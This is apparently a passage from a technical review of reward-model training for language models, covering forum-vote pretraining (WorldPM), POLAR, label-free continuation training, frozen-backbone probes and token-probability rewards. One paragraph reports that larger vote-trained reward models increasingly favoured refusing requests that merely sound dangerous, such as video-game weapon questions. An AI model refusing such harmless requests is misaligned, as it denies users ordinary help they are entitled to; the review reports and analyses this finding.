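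On the MATH pairs, with 7,000 labels and no forum votes, the 72-billion-parameter model scored below the 7-billion-parameter one, 69.9 against 71.0, although it had surely learned more mathematics in pretraining. WorldPM raised the larger model's accuracy by 7.2 points and the smaller one's by 0.6. Tests of programming and instruction following show the same pattern. A few thousand labels were evidently too few to train the larger model to use its knowledge when scoring answers, and forum votes provided much of the training it lacked. The smaller model gained less because it had less knowledge to use. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that votes help large backbones most. A reward model's accuracy after a little training can therefore greatly understate what its backbone learned in pretraining.

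Accuracy in predicting human votes is harder to improve. With 7,000 labels, WorldPM added 1.6 points to the 7-billion-parameter model, about as much as the 1.4 points gained by using a backbone ten times larger.

The table shows the average gain from WorldPM, in percentage points, across all 18 accuracy tests in the published results, with and without style control.

| Backbone | Style control | 7,000 labels | 100,000 labels | 800,000 labels |
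|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Yes | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 7 billion | No | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 72 billion | Yes | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 72 billion | No | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Gains are largest with the fewest labels, as Askell and colleagues found, but in WorldPM they persist with many more labels. One reason may be that Anthropic tested its models on the same kind of data as the final training set, while most of WorldPM's tests use different kinds. Forum votes cover a wide range of questions, including some that even a large set of final labels can miss. The three datasets also differ in who labelled them and what they contain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of label count.

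For the smaller model, the gain is about twice as large without style control, because style control corrects both models' scores for length and formatting, including those of the model that hasn't learned to ignore them. On RM-Bench's chat pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 alone scored 51.9%, about the same as guessing, and 78.3% with style control. With WorldPM, it scored 65.1% without style control and 82.2% with it. The gain from votes is therefore 13 points without style control and 4 with it. The 13-point figure is the relevant one for a developer who plans to use the reward model's scores without correction.

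Forum votes can replace many final labels for some purposes. Under style control, the 7-billion-parameter WorldPM model with 7,000 labels averaged 78.5 over the 18 tests, against 78.6 for the model trained on 800,000 labels and no forum votes. The WorldPM model did at least as well on every planted-flaw and safety test, but worse on human votes and on nearly all the tests with right answers, by as much as 7 points on MATH.

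### Where votes hurt or helped little

At 72 billion parameters with 800,000 labels, starting from WorldPM lowered accuracy on 7 of the 18 tests. RM-Bench mathematics fell from 87.8 to 86.2, and detection of factual errors in chat fell from 85.7 to 84.5. With 100,000 labels, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.3 points on RewardBench's safety pairs. Even with 7,000 labels, its accuracy at judging whether responses followed precise instructions fell from 58.8 to 57.3. Wang and colleagues report only one score for each setting, so it's hard to tell which of the smaller losses are real.

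As the larger models trained on more votes, they increasingly favored refusing requests that only sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. This plausibly explains the safety results, because a benchmark that counts such requests as harmless scores a preference for refusal as an error.

The researchers also used reward models trained on Alibaba's internal preference data to train a 32-billion-parameter chatbot with reinforcement learning. Starting the reward model from WorldPM raised the chatbot's scores on internal evaluations by 7.9 points in coding, 5.0 in following instructions, 4.6 in creative writing, 2.3 in mathematics and 1.1 on open-ended questions. The abstract's "4% to 8%" covers only the three largest gains and refers to points, unlike the paper's other percentages.

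WorldPM's benefits are clearest in mathematics and coding, where developers often need a reward model less because, as Wang and colleagues note, programs can now check many answers directly. They consider reward models indispensable for subjective judgements, where they expect better labelling to help more than further training on votes.

### Binary or ranked pairs

Wang and colleagues write that they follow Anthropic's "binary preference modeling approach", which Askell and colleagues had found better than ranking. But the WorldPM paper's description of the training suggests ordinary ranking, because each pair contains two different replies to a post. Neither the published training examples nor the code for using the model includes the "GOOD" and "BAD" labels that the binary approach needs. Wang and colleagues may have taken "binary" to mean a choice between two responses.

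WorldPM evidently achieved its gains without binarisation, the method that had done better in 2021. Binarisation might have increased those gains, or its advantage might disappear with better data and larger models. Wang and colleagues didn't compare training with and without it.

WorldPM also describes training on the preference loss alone, which in Anthropic's experiments did harm when final pairs were plentiful. WorldPM's average gain shrank almost to zero at 72 billion parameters with 800,000 labels, but it didn't become negative. This suggests Anthropic's warning is less general than it seemed, though adding a language-modelling loss might still have preserved more of the gain.

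Wang and colleagues also don't say whether WorldPM's Qwen2.5 backbone was the pretrained or the instruction-tuned version. Malik and colleagues found that this choice affects a reward model's scores. If WorldPM started from pretrained models, instruction tuning might have provided some of the benefit that WorldPM showed with 7,000 labels.

### Work since May 2025

No independent group appears to have repeated the scaling runs. Alibaba released the 72-billion-parameter model and versions trained on each of the three final datasets, but the Hugging Face page for the paper by Wang and colleagues linked to no dataset as of August 2026. Other researchers could collect similar pairs from Stack Exchange's public posts, but they would still have to pay to train a 72-billion-parameter model.

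Later researchers have mostly used WorldPM as a baseline. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* reports that its 7-billion-parameter reward model beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. The smaller model had an important advantage because it compares each response with a reference answer, while WorldPM is given only the prompt and the response.

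Without style control, the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model scored 65.5% on Chatbot Arena votes after training on 7,000 labels and 68.3% after training on 800,000. Liu and colleagues' Skywork reward models, trained on 26 million carefully checked pairs, scored 65.3% with 0.6 billion parameters and 70.6% with 8 billion. Checked comparisons of chatbot answers seem far more useful than a similar number of forum votes for predicting what chatbot users like.

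Chatbot users also give free feedback in their follow-up messages. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, looked for it in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations. They used a language model to classify each follow-up message by how satisfied the user sounded with the previous answer. About 82% of messages expressed no clear opinion, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. After further processing, the researchers had 186,000 labelled responses, which they used to train reward models on Qwen3.

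Peng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 62.5% on human votes and 86.0% on RewardBench, close to the 62.8% and 84.4% that Wang and colleagues got from 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs. The backbones and test procedures differ, so the comparison is only rough. Peng and colleagues also found that, for a given number of examples, feedback from ten times as many users produced a more accurate reward model. This is one reason to use public votes, which reflect the judgement of far more people than a paid team's ratings do.

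Chat feedback needs careful cleaning because users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those complaints learns to penalise refusals. On pairs where refusal was the better response, correcting just 572 labels based on such complaints raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4%.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) points out that popular items appear more often on the web, so a pretrained model may predict that something was popular because it has seen it many times. Qwen2.5 had probably read many of the Stack Exchange answers on which Wang and colleagues trained it. This familiarity could inflate WorldPM's accuracy on held-out votes, including the 82% on pairs where the longer answer won and the 57% on pairs where the shorter one did. It can't easily explain the gains on outside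 tests, where chatbots wrote the responses, and it may even have reduced those gains by letting the model predict votes without judging the answers.

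## Pretraining a reward model on text without votes

Public votes are free, but they exist only for text that people have posted and voted on. Two research groups have tried to avoid the need for votes by automatically building comparisons from unlabelled text. One group trains a reward model to recognise whether the same language model wrote two passages, and the other trains it to recognise a document's real continuation. Neither kind of comparison includes a judgement about which text is better. If such training makes a reward model more accurate, the model's ability to judge quality must come largely from its backbone or from labels it gets later.

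### Learning to tell language models apart

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* introduces POLAR (Policy Discriminative Learning), a method from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, here a language model writing responses. Reinforcement learning moves the language model from its current behaviour towards a target behaviour, so the researchers reasoned that a reward model could start by learning to measure how different two policies are, before people choose the target.

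The researchers built each comparison in four steps:

1. Cut up to 1,024 tokens from the start of an ordinary document.
2. Pick two language models, A and B, at random from a pool of 184.
3. Have A continue the text twice and B continue it once.
4. Use one of A's continuations as a reference, and train the reward model to score A's other continuation above B's.

The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, except that the reward model sees the reference whenever it scores a text:

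loss = log(1 + exp(score of B's text − score of A's second text))

The pool held 53 pretrained models, 53 chat models and 78 copies of a single model saved during its pretraining. Together they generated 3.6 trillion tokens, about 99% of them from models without instruction tuning.

POLAR comes in two sizes, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, both built on pretrained InternLM2.5 backbones. The larger one trained on all 3.6 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the 4 trillion in its ordinary pretraining. This took 912 GPUs about a week, in addition to the compute used to generate the text.

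Only the last stage uses human judgement. Company staff ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response became the reference, and training pushed the score of the second-best above the score of the worst. This stage took half an hour on 16 GPUs.

The researchers also trained five smaller models, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, to see how the loss on held-out comparisons depends on the number of parameters (N) and the training compute (C). It closely followed two power laws:

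loss = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425)

loss = 2.4 × C^(−0.0342)

Doubling the model's size cuts the loss by about 3%, and doubling the compute cuts it by about 2%. But this loss measures how well a model tells policies apart, not how well it predicts human preferences. The 7-billion-parameter POLAR was only 2.3 points more accurate at predicting preferences than the 1.8-billion-parameter one.

### What the reference answer contributes

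The paper's abstract reports that POLAR raised accuracy from 54.8% to 81.0% on STEM questions and from 57.9% to 85.5% on creative writing. The lower figures are the best scores among five existing reward models: two InternLM2-Reward models with 7 and 20 billion parameters, two early Skywork models with 8 and 27 billion, and the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM that Wang and colleagues had trained further on UltraFeedback.

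The reference answer gave POLAR an advantage in this comparison. Each test question came with three ranked responses, and POLAR saw the best one before choosing between the other two. When the researchers added the reference to the baselines' prompts, average accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.5% for the larger InternLM2 model and from 72.4% to 70.6% for the larger Skywork model. Neither model had been trained to use a reference, so this test doesn't remove POLAR's advantage.

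A much simpler method gives an idea of how much the reference helps. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers used one from OpenAI to pick the response closer to the reference. It scored 72.9% on STEM and 78.1% on creative writing, far above the five reward models.

The most useful evidence is a control in the paper's appendix. The researchers trained the same backbones on the same human rankings without the POLAR stage, and then again without the reference.

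| Training | Average, 1.8 billion | Average, 7 billion | STEM, 7 billion | Creative writing, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR stage, then human rankings with a reference | 74.0 | 76.3 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Human rankings with a reference | 72.6 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 86.8 |
| Human rankings without a reference | 63.3 | 70.8 | 54.8 | 65.8 |

The reference accounts for almost all of the improvement. It raised the smaller model's average by 9.3 points and the larger model's by 5.7. The POLAR stage raised the smaller model's average by 1.4 points and lowered the larger model's by 0.2. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of about 84 STEM questions and 76 creative-writing questions. If those sizes are right, the POLAR stage changed the larger model's score by three STEM questions and one creative-writing question.

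The paper also argues that POLAR needs far fewer labels than other reward models, and lists 40 million labelled samples for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork baseline. But elsewhere it gives that model's training set as 80,000 pairs, fewer than POLAR's 150,000 rankings.

Before training on human rankings, the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR scored 66.3% on average, about the same as the embedding model's 65.5%. Training on trillions of tokens had apparently produced a good measure of resemblance to a reference answer, which predicts preferences moderately well when the reference is the best answer available. Training on human rankings then provided the remaining accuracy, and it worked almost as well on a backbone without the POLAR stage.

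### A benefit that accuracy misses

The POLAR stage did help when the researchers used the reward models to train a chatbot, and it helped more than the references did. The chatbot, InternLM3 with 8 billion parameters, averaged 56.5 on 20 benchmarks before this training. It reached 63.2 with the 7-billion-parameter POLAR as the reward model, 60.8 with the version that had skipped the POLAR stage, and 59.7 with the version that had also done without references. With the smaller reward models, the three scores were 62.6, 59.5 and 57.6.

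One possible reason is that the references came from stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A reward model trained on trillions of tokens to recognise an author's habits may be especially good at getting a chatbot to answer like a stronger model. The researchers' worked example fits this. When the reference was a short statement that "strawberry" contains three r's, a reworded version scored −1.3. A correct answer that spelled out the word and counted the letters scored −6.5, not far above a plain wrong answer at −9.5. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because training the chatbot directly on the reference answers left its average at 56.4.

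### Preferring the true continuation

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simpler kind of comparison and far less data. Their method, reward-based scaling, cuts web pages into chunks and splits each chunk into a beginning and a continuation. The reward model learns to score the true continuation of each beginning above continuations from other chunks.

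Here is an invented example with three chunks. The numbers are the scores that a reward model might give each combination.

| Beginning | "5, because 9 + 16 = 25" | "55, because 10 × 11 / 2 = 55" | "1/2, because 3 of 6 faces are even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right triangle with short sides 3 and 4 has a long side of | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The whole numbers from 1 to 10 add up to | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A die shows an even number with probability | 0 | −1 | 1 |

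The true continuations lie on the diagonal. In the first row, the true continuation scores 2 points and 1 point higher than the other two, which gives Bradley–Terry losses of 0.13 and 0.31, or 0.22 on average. The other two are also correct mathematics and score lower only because they answer a different question.

In the real data, each beginning had 512 tokens and each continuation 1,024. Each batch had 32 chunks, so every beginning had one true continuation and 31 false ones, which gave 992 comparisons per batch. Fan and colleagues also added a small penalty on the square of every score to keep the scores near zero.

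They used 11 million tokens of mathematical web text, mostly from the FineMath collection. The version they posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, has about 7,000 chunks, enough for roughly 220 weight updates at 32 chunks per batch.

### Measured against an untrained layer

This training raised the average RewardBench 2 score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model without instruction tuning by up to 7.7 points. The gains reached 16.1 points on mathematics, 5.4 on safety and 7.4 on the remaining categories. These are the highest gains at any point during training, so the choice of when to stop depended partly on the benchmark itself.

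The starting point was the same backbone with a randomly initialised scoring layer. Across five initialisations, these models averaged about 26 on RewardBench 2, barely above chance, so almost any useful training should improve on that. POLAR's comparison was much harder because its control had been trained on 150,000 human rankings.

The abstract describes the 7.7-point gain as a result "across models", but the detailed gains all come from the 3-billion-parameter Llama. For the other backbones, Fan and colleagues report only scores after training.

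| Backbone | Earlier training | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Pretraining only | 60.0 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Pretraining only | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Instruction-tuned | 70.0 | 46.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Instruction-tuned | 73.8 | 57.0 |

Reward models trained on labels score much higher. The Skywork reward model built on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 reached 74.7 on RewardBench 2 after training on 26 million pairs. The gap is smaller for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which scored 73.3 after Malik and colleagues trained it on about 350,000 labelled pairs. A score of 57.0 without labels in reward-model training is impressive, but this backbone had already been through instruction tuning, which often uses preference data.

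The untrained scoring layer was a surprisingly strong baseline in reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot on the MATH competition problems. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with the trained reward model and to 39.9% with the untrained version, so training on the web text accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points. On the other three combinations of chatbot and test, the trained reward model beat the untrained one by about a point.

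Label-free training is partly meant to save money on labels, but it is more interesting as a test of what a backbone has already learned. Labels from language models are cheap. Fan and colleagues estimate that a GPT-4-class model could write and judge the 340,000 pairs in their version of UltraFeedback for about $2,200.

### Drawn out or newly taught

Seven thousand chunks of web text are hardly enough to teach a model much mathematics, since they add only about a millionth to Llama 3.2's pretraining data. FineMath also comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages routinely used for pretraining, so the backbone may already have been trained on many of the same pages. The natural explanation is that the model could already distinguish continuations that make sense from those that don't, and that training connected this ability to the new scoring layer. Fan and colleagues similarly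 suggest that much of the supervision usually credited to human preferences may be "latent in large text corpora".

The improvement on safety supports the same conclusion, since pages about mathematics contain few examples of a chatbot refusing a dangerous request. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reward model that came to favour short or cautious responses for any reason would score better on tests where refusal is correct, and the paper doesn't control for this.

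Other results suggest that the comparisons also teach something specific. Mathematics, the subject of the training text, improved about three times as much as safety. FineMath gave an average gain of 7.7 points, while a lower-quality mathematics collection gave 5.3. If training only brought out a general sense of good writing that the model already had, the choice between two sets of mathematics pages should have made little difference.

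The way the researchers cut the text mattered even more. The average gain was 7.7 points when they allowed cuts in the middle of a sentence, but only 0.8 when they cut only between sentences. They attribute the difference to how easy the false continuations were to reject. Cutting only between sentences meant discarding many passages, so the chunks left in a batch more often came from unrelated pages, and a model could reject the false continuations by topic alone. When cuts within sentences were allowed, a batch often contained neighbouring chunks of one page, so the model had to check whether the details matched. Using fewer false continuations also reduced the average gain, which fell to 1.0 point with batches of 8 instead of 32.

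Much of RewardBench 2 tests whether a response's details match the prompt, because a wrong answer to a mathematics problem often contains a step that doesn't follow. The training could therefore raise scores by teaching the model to check for consistency. But checking helps only if the model can tell whether one step follows from another, and 7,000 chunks are too few to teach that from nothing. The two explanations are compatible if pretraining supplies the ability and the comparisons determine which abilities affect the score.

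Another way to check is to train the models on labels afterward. Fan and colleagues trained three versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama on the same mixture of four preference datasets and measured the gains on RewardBench 2.

| Starting point | Mathematics | Safety | Other categories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | +19.7 | +8.1 | +1.6 | +6.5 |
| Pretraining, then web-text comparisons | +21.4 | +24.4 | +2.0 | +10.4 |
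| Instruction-tuned | +19.4 | +22.6 | +7.8 | +13.1 |

The web-text stage made little difference to the gain on mathematics, the subject it covered, but tripled the gain on safety. The model could have learned about refusals from Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, which are part of the labelled mixture. The web text seems to have made those labels easier to learn from, much as preference-model pretraining on votes helped Anthropic's large models learn from a few hundred final pairs. The paper reports gains rather than final scores, so the table doesn't show which version was most accurate.

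The scores by backbone fit the idea that most of the ability comes from earlier training. After training on nearly the same small amount of text, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored more than 20 points higher than the 3-billion-parameter Llama on RewardBench 2. The two models differ in size, pretraining and instruction tuning, and Fan and colleagues note that the Qwen models scored higher even before the web-text training. Copies of Pythia saved during pretraining would allow a better test. If the web text mainly draws out existing knowledge, later copies should gain more from it than earlier ones.

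## What can be read from a backbone whose weights are left alone

If a backbone already represents what makes one response better than another, a reward model should work without changing the backbone's weights. Researchers test this by freezing the backbone and training only the layer that produces the score. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, that layer has 2,048 weights. Training so few weights can't teach a model mathematics or politeness, so an accurate score has to rely on features the backbone already computes.

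### Training one layer

The score is the usual weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state h:

score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Training changes only the weights w. Suppose the hidden state had three numbers, (2, 1, −1) for response A and (1, 3, 0) for response B, and w was (1, −0.5, 0.5). A would score 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and B would score 1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5. If raters preferred B, training would adjust the three weights and leave both hidden states unchanged.

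The gap between the two scores is w · (h_A − h_B), so training fits a single direction, w, along which preferred responses should lie further than rejected ones. The Bradley–Terry loss has no false minima in w where training could get stuck, so low accuracy usually means that the labels are too few or too noisy, or that a weighted sum can't extract the relevant features.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much the type of readout can matter. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, a linear layer on a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter model called Ouro picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network on the same backbone picked it 64.9% of the time. A linear layer's accuracy is therefore a minimum estimate of what the backbone represents. Kirin calls the preference signal weak, but the labels are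 also noisy. Yao and colleagues' fully fine-tuned Llama models reached only 66.8% and 68.4% on pairs drawn from Anthropic's data. The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2%, but that result did not hold after the evaluation was corrected.

### The same backbone, frozen and fine-tuned

A fair test is to train reward models on a frozen and an unfrozen copy of one backbone, using the same labels. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) did this with Google's Gemma 2B in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, using up to 400,000 pairs from a collection of public preference data. They fine-tuned the unfrozen copy with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices throughout the network and so changes the hidden states.

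| Training pairs | Backbone | Held-out pairs, same source | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

HHH Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the MT-Bench pairs carry human judgements of chatbot answers. Both differ from the training data.

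Training on fifty times as many labels raised the frozen model's accuracy on the training source by only 1.6 points, compared with 6.0 for the fine-tuned model. A few thousand labels are apparently enough to train the new layer, after which the fixed features limit accuracy. With 400,000 labels, the frozen model scored 13.8 points above chance on this test and the fine-tuned model 22.1, so the existing features were enough for about 60% of the fine-tuned model's margin over chance. That share can't all be attributed to pretraining, because this version of Gemma was also instruction-tuned. The paper calls the added layer nonlinear in one place and linear in another, so it's also unclear how simple the layer was.

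With 8,000 labels, fine-tuning the backbone raised accuracy on the training source but lowered it by 3.7 points on HHH Alignment. That benchmark has only about 200 comparisons, so the drop amounts to roughly eight of them, and the fine-tuned and frozen models tied on MT-Bench. The drop suggests that fine-tuning may hurt accuracy on other sources, but it is small and comes from one backbone.

Comparisons between different backbones are much harder to interpret. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) compares a linear reward model with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 to justify using the linear model in a method for protecting raters' privacy. On Anthropic's preference comparisons, the linear model scored 66% and GPT-2 scored 62%. But the linear model used features from a modern sentence-embedding model, while GPT-2 dates from 2019.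 The four-point difference could come entirely from better features, so it doesn't show that freezing a backbone is better than fine-tuning it.

### How fine-tuning can damage features

Yang and colleagues explain the reversal on HHH Alignment with earlier research on image models. The new layer starts with random weights, and these determine how training first changes the backbone. If p is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong choice, one step of training pushes the hidden states as follows:

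- the winner's hidden state moves in proportion to p × w
- the loser's hidden state moves in proportion to −p × w

At the start of training, p is about one half and w is random, so the largest updates move the hidden states in a direction unrelated to quality. The new layer then adapts to the changed hidden states. The hidden states of responses unlike the training data may have changed differently, in which case the new layer no longer matches them. Freezing the backbone avoids this because the features of every text stay fixed during training.

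With more labels, training lasts long enough for w to become useful, and the training pairs cover more of the cases the model will have to judge. Fine-tuning can also build features that the backbone lacked. These gains then outweigh the initial damage.

Ordinary overfitting could produce the same reversal. A fine-tuned model has many more adjustable weights than a single layer, and with 8,000 pairs it may learn quirks of the training source that are useless elsewhere. Training the new layer first and then unfreezing the backbone would help separate the explanations, because it removes the random pushes but still lets the model overfit. Yang and colleagues' own method, which preserves the backbone's ability to generate text during reward training, beat both versions on all three tests with 8,000 labels, which is some evidence for damage. Any damage is partial, since reward models still show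 differences in values inherited from their base models after fine-tuning.

### Few features, and not always in the last layer

Yao and colleagues froze a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters that had only been pretrained, so instruction tuning can't explain its results. In their plot of the accuracies, a penalty on non-zero weights improved accuracy by at least 3%. With 800 training pairs from rm-static, the trained layer used about 4.5% of the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state (roughly 92), and with 3,200 pairs it used about 7.5% (154). The proportions on SHP were almost the same.

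The penalty helps because 800 pairs are fewer than 2,048 weights. An unpenalised layer can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, without learning anything general. In Yao and colleagues' theory, the estimation error grows with d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs. If only a small number of features, k, are assumed to matter, the error grows with k × log(d/k)/n instead. If 100 of 2,048 features mattered, the second expression would be about a seventh of the first, ignoring constants. A frozen backbone's accuracy with a few hundred labels may therefore depend more on how the layer is trained than on the backbone. The number of features used also rose with the number of labels, so the 92 features aren't everything in Llama that relates to preference.

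Most reward models read the last layer of the backbone, which pretraining shaped for predicting the next token. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, looked further down. They used frozen, instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, and averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of a response:

score = w · (average hidden state of the response at the chosen layer)

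The best layer was 4 layers below the last in the model with 2 billion parameters, 6 below in the one with 4 billion, and 12 below in those with 8 and 32 billion. In the 4-billion-parameter model, using the best layer instead of the last raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, a test of judging responses about images. The researchers chose the layer on this same benchmark, so some of the gain may be luck, but the chosen layer also did better than the last on a benchmark they hadn't used to choose it.

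The training pairs needed no raters. Each pair consisted of a caption that someone had written for an image and an altered version of it, for instance with the colour of a fence changed, and the layer was trained to prefer the original. The 2-billion-parameter model was also trained on the same number of pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of responses labelled by AI.

| 15,000 training pairs | Backbone | Whole benchmark | Five categories |
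|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 57.7 | 54.4 |
| RLAIF-V | Fine-tuned | 68.6 | 61.3 |
| Altered captions | Frozen | 68.2 | 58.4 |

The five categories leave out safety, where response length largely decided the result. Fine-tuning on RLAIF-V clearly beat keeping the backbone frozen, even though the benchmark differs from the training data, so the reversal Yang and colleagues found with 8,000 pairs does not hold for every small dataset. With the same frozen backbone, a linear layer trained on the altered captions scored four points higher than one trained on RLAIF-V. A linear layer's score therefore depends on the comparisons it learns from as well as on what the backbone contains.

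### Accuracy and choosing the best response

Developers often use a reward model to choose the best of several responses, but higher benchmark accuracy does not guarantee better choices. Li, Fan and colleagues had a model write 16 captions for each image and used different scoring layers to choose one. They measured how often the chosen caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture.

Layers trained on altered captions chose captions no better than the one the model would normally have produced. The researchers then trained a layer on 3,462 pairs of the model's own answers, which automatic checks had marked as right or wrong. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, another benchmark of responses about images, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two layers trained on altered captions. But it reduced the rate of captions with invented objects by 5.1 points. A developer selecting by benchmark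 accuracy would therefore have rejected the layer that chose captions best, although the comparison favours that layer because the same kind of check supplied both the caption labels and the final measurement.

Layers that score about the same on one test can also score differently on another. Two layers trained on separate quarters of the altered captions scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the five categories, but 72.0% and 78.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination questions. Both used the same backbone, so the difference came from the training pairs.

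### Rewards from token probabilities

One can also get a score without training any layer. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalist Reward Models* that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model, which can be recovered from the language model's token probabilities.

The argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an expert's behaviour what reward the expert seems to be pursuing. The expert is whoever wrote the training text, and each token is an action. One version fits a function Q, which estimates the total reward still to come if the writer chooses a given token. Q is chosen to make the writer's actual choices as probable as possible. Next-token prediction has the same objective, so the model's logits, which are its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, are a solution for Q.

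The reward for a single token is then its Q minus V, the value of the text once that token is in place:

reward = Q(text so far, token) − V(text after the token)

V is α × log of the sum of exp(Q/α) over all possible next tokens, with α a constant. Since α times the log-probability of a token equals its Q minus the value of the text before it, the reward can be rewritten as:

reward = α × log P(token) + V(text before) − V(text after)

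Adding up the rewards for a whole response cancels every V except the first, which leaves:

total reward = α × log P(response given the prompt) + V(prompt)

Two responses to the same prompt share the last term. The model therefore "prefers" whichever response it considers more probable.

Scoring responses by their total log-probability puts long responses at a disadvantage, because every token lowers the total. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 50% each has a log-probability of −69, while one of 200 tokens at 60% each has −102, even though each of its tokens was more predictable.

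The proof also assumes that the writers were pursuing the reward that developers care about. That is reasonable for expert answers, but much less so for the web, where people also write spam and repeat mistakes. Li, Xu and colleagues bound the difference between the true and recovered preference probabilities by α × H × ε / 2, where H is the response length and ε is the model's largest error in log-probability. With α at 1, a length of 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is already the most that two probabilities can differ. For responses of ordinary length, the bound is therefore uninformative unless the model is almost perfect.

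In the main test, the method averaged 70.2% on RM-Bench, against 70.1% for an early Skywork reward model trained on preference pairs. It scored higher than Skywork on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) but lower on mathematics (56.7% against 60.6%), code and safety. The average was 64.6% when the score was instead the probability the same model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct.

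The model in this test was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the result doesn't show what pretraining alone provides. Alibaba's instruction tuning for Qwen2.5 included training on preferences, which makes preferred responses more probable. The proof covers only next-token prediction, so it doesn't apply to a model tuned this way. A fairer test would compare the instruction-tuned model with the pretrained version of Qwen2.5 on the same pairs.

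Other evidence for token probabilities is weaker. In one test by Stiennon and colleagues, token probabilities predicted raters' choices no better than chance. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, scoring responses by their probability gave 52.5% to 56.9% on VL-RewardBench for the three smaller Qwen3-VL models, even though these were instruction-tuned. Linear layers on the same backbones scored 66.9% to 68.2%.

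### Features the model may never use

The main objection to frozen-backbone experiments is that a linear layer can find a feature that the model itself never used to judge quality. Hidden states carry information about length, topic, tone and much else, and training will use whatever predicts the labels. In Li, Fan and colleagues' experiments, the layers on the 2-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models were trained on the same kind of altered captions, but the first came to favour short responses and the second long ones. Their accuracies on the safety category were 99.8% and 18.7% respectively, and both are weak evidence of what the backbones had learned about safety.

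The objection only partly affects estimates of how much pretraining contributes to accuracy. A feature that comes from pretraining helps the reward model whether or not the original model used it. But some features, such as length, could also be read from a network with random weights. Training the same layer on a randomly initialised copy of the backbone would show how much accuracy is available without pretraining.

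The objection is more serious for the claim that a backbone already knows which response is better. One way to check that claim is to prompt the backbone to judge the responses itself. On MMRB2, a benchmark that covers generating and editing images as well as reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL averaged 64.6% this way, while the linear layer on its hidden states averaged 59.9%. The model can evidently judge quality when prompted, but it may rely on different features from those the layer uses. Researchers could test this by shifting the hidden states along w and checking whether the model's own judgments change.

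## Reward models trained on the model's own labels

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had pretrained models label a whole set of comparisons so that the labels were consistent with one another, rather than prompting the models to judge each pair separately. They then trained the models on those labels. If a reward model trained this way is as accurate as one trained on human labels, the human labels added little that pretraining hadn't already provided.

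### Searching for labels that fit together

The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), turns each comparison into a claim such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", which the model labels true or false. People write the claim but supply no labels. ICM gives a set of labels D this score:

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is called mutual predictability. To calculate it, the researchers take each example in turn, put all the other examples and their labels in the prompt, and record the probability the model gives to the remaining label. P(D) is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. It is never above zero, and it is close to zero when every label is easy to guess from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single rule.

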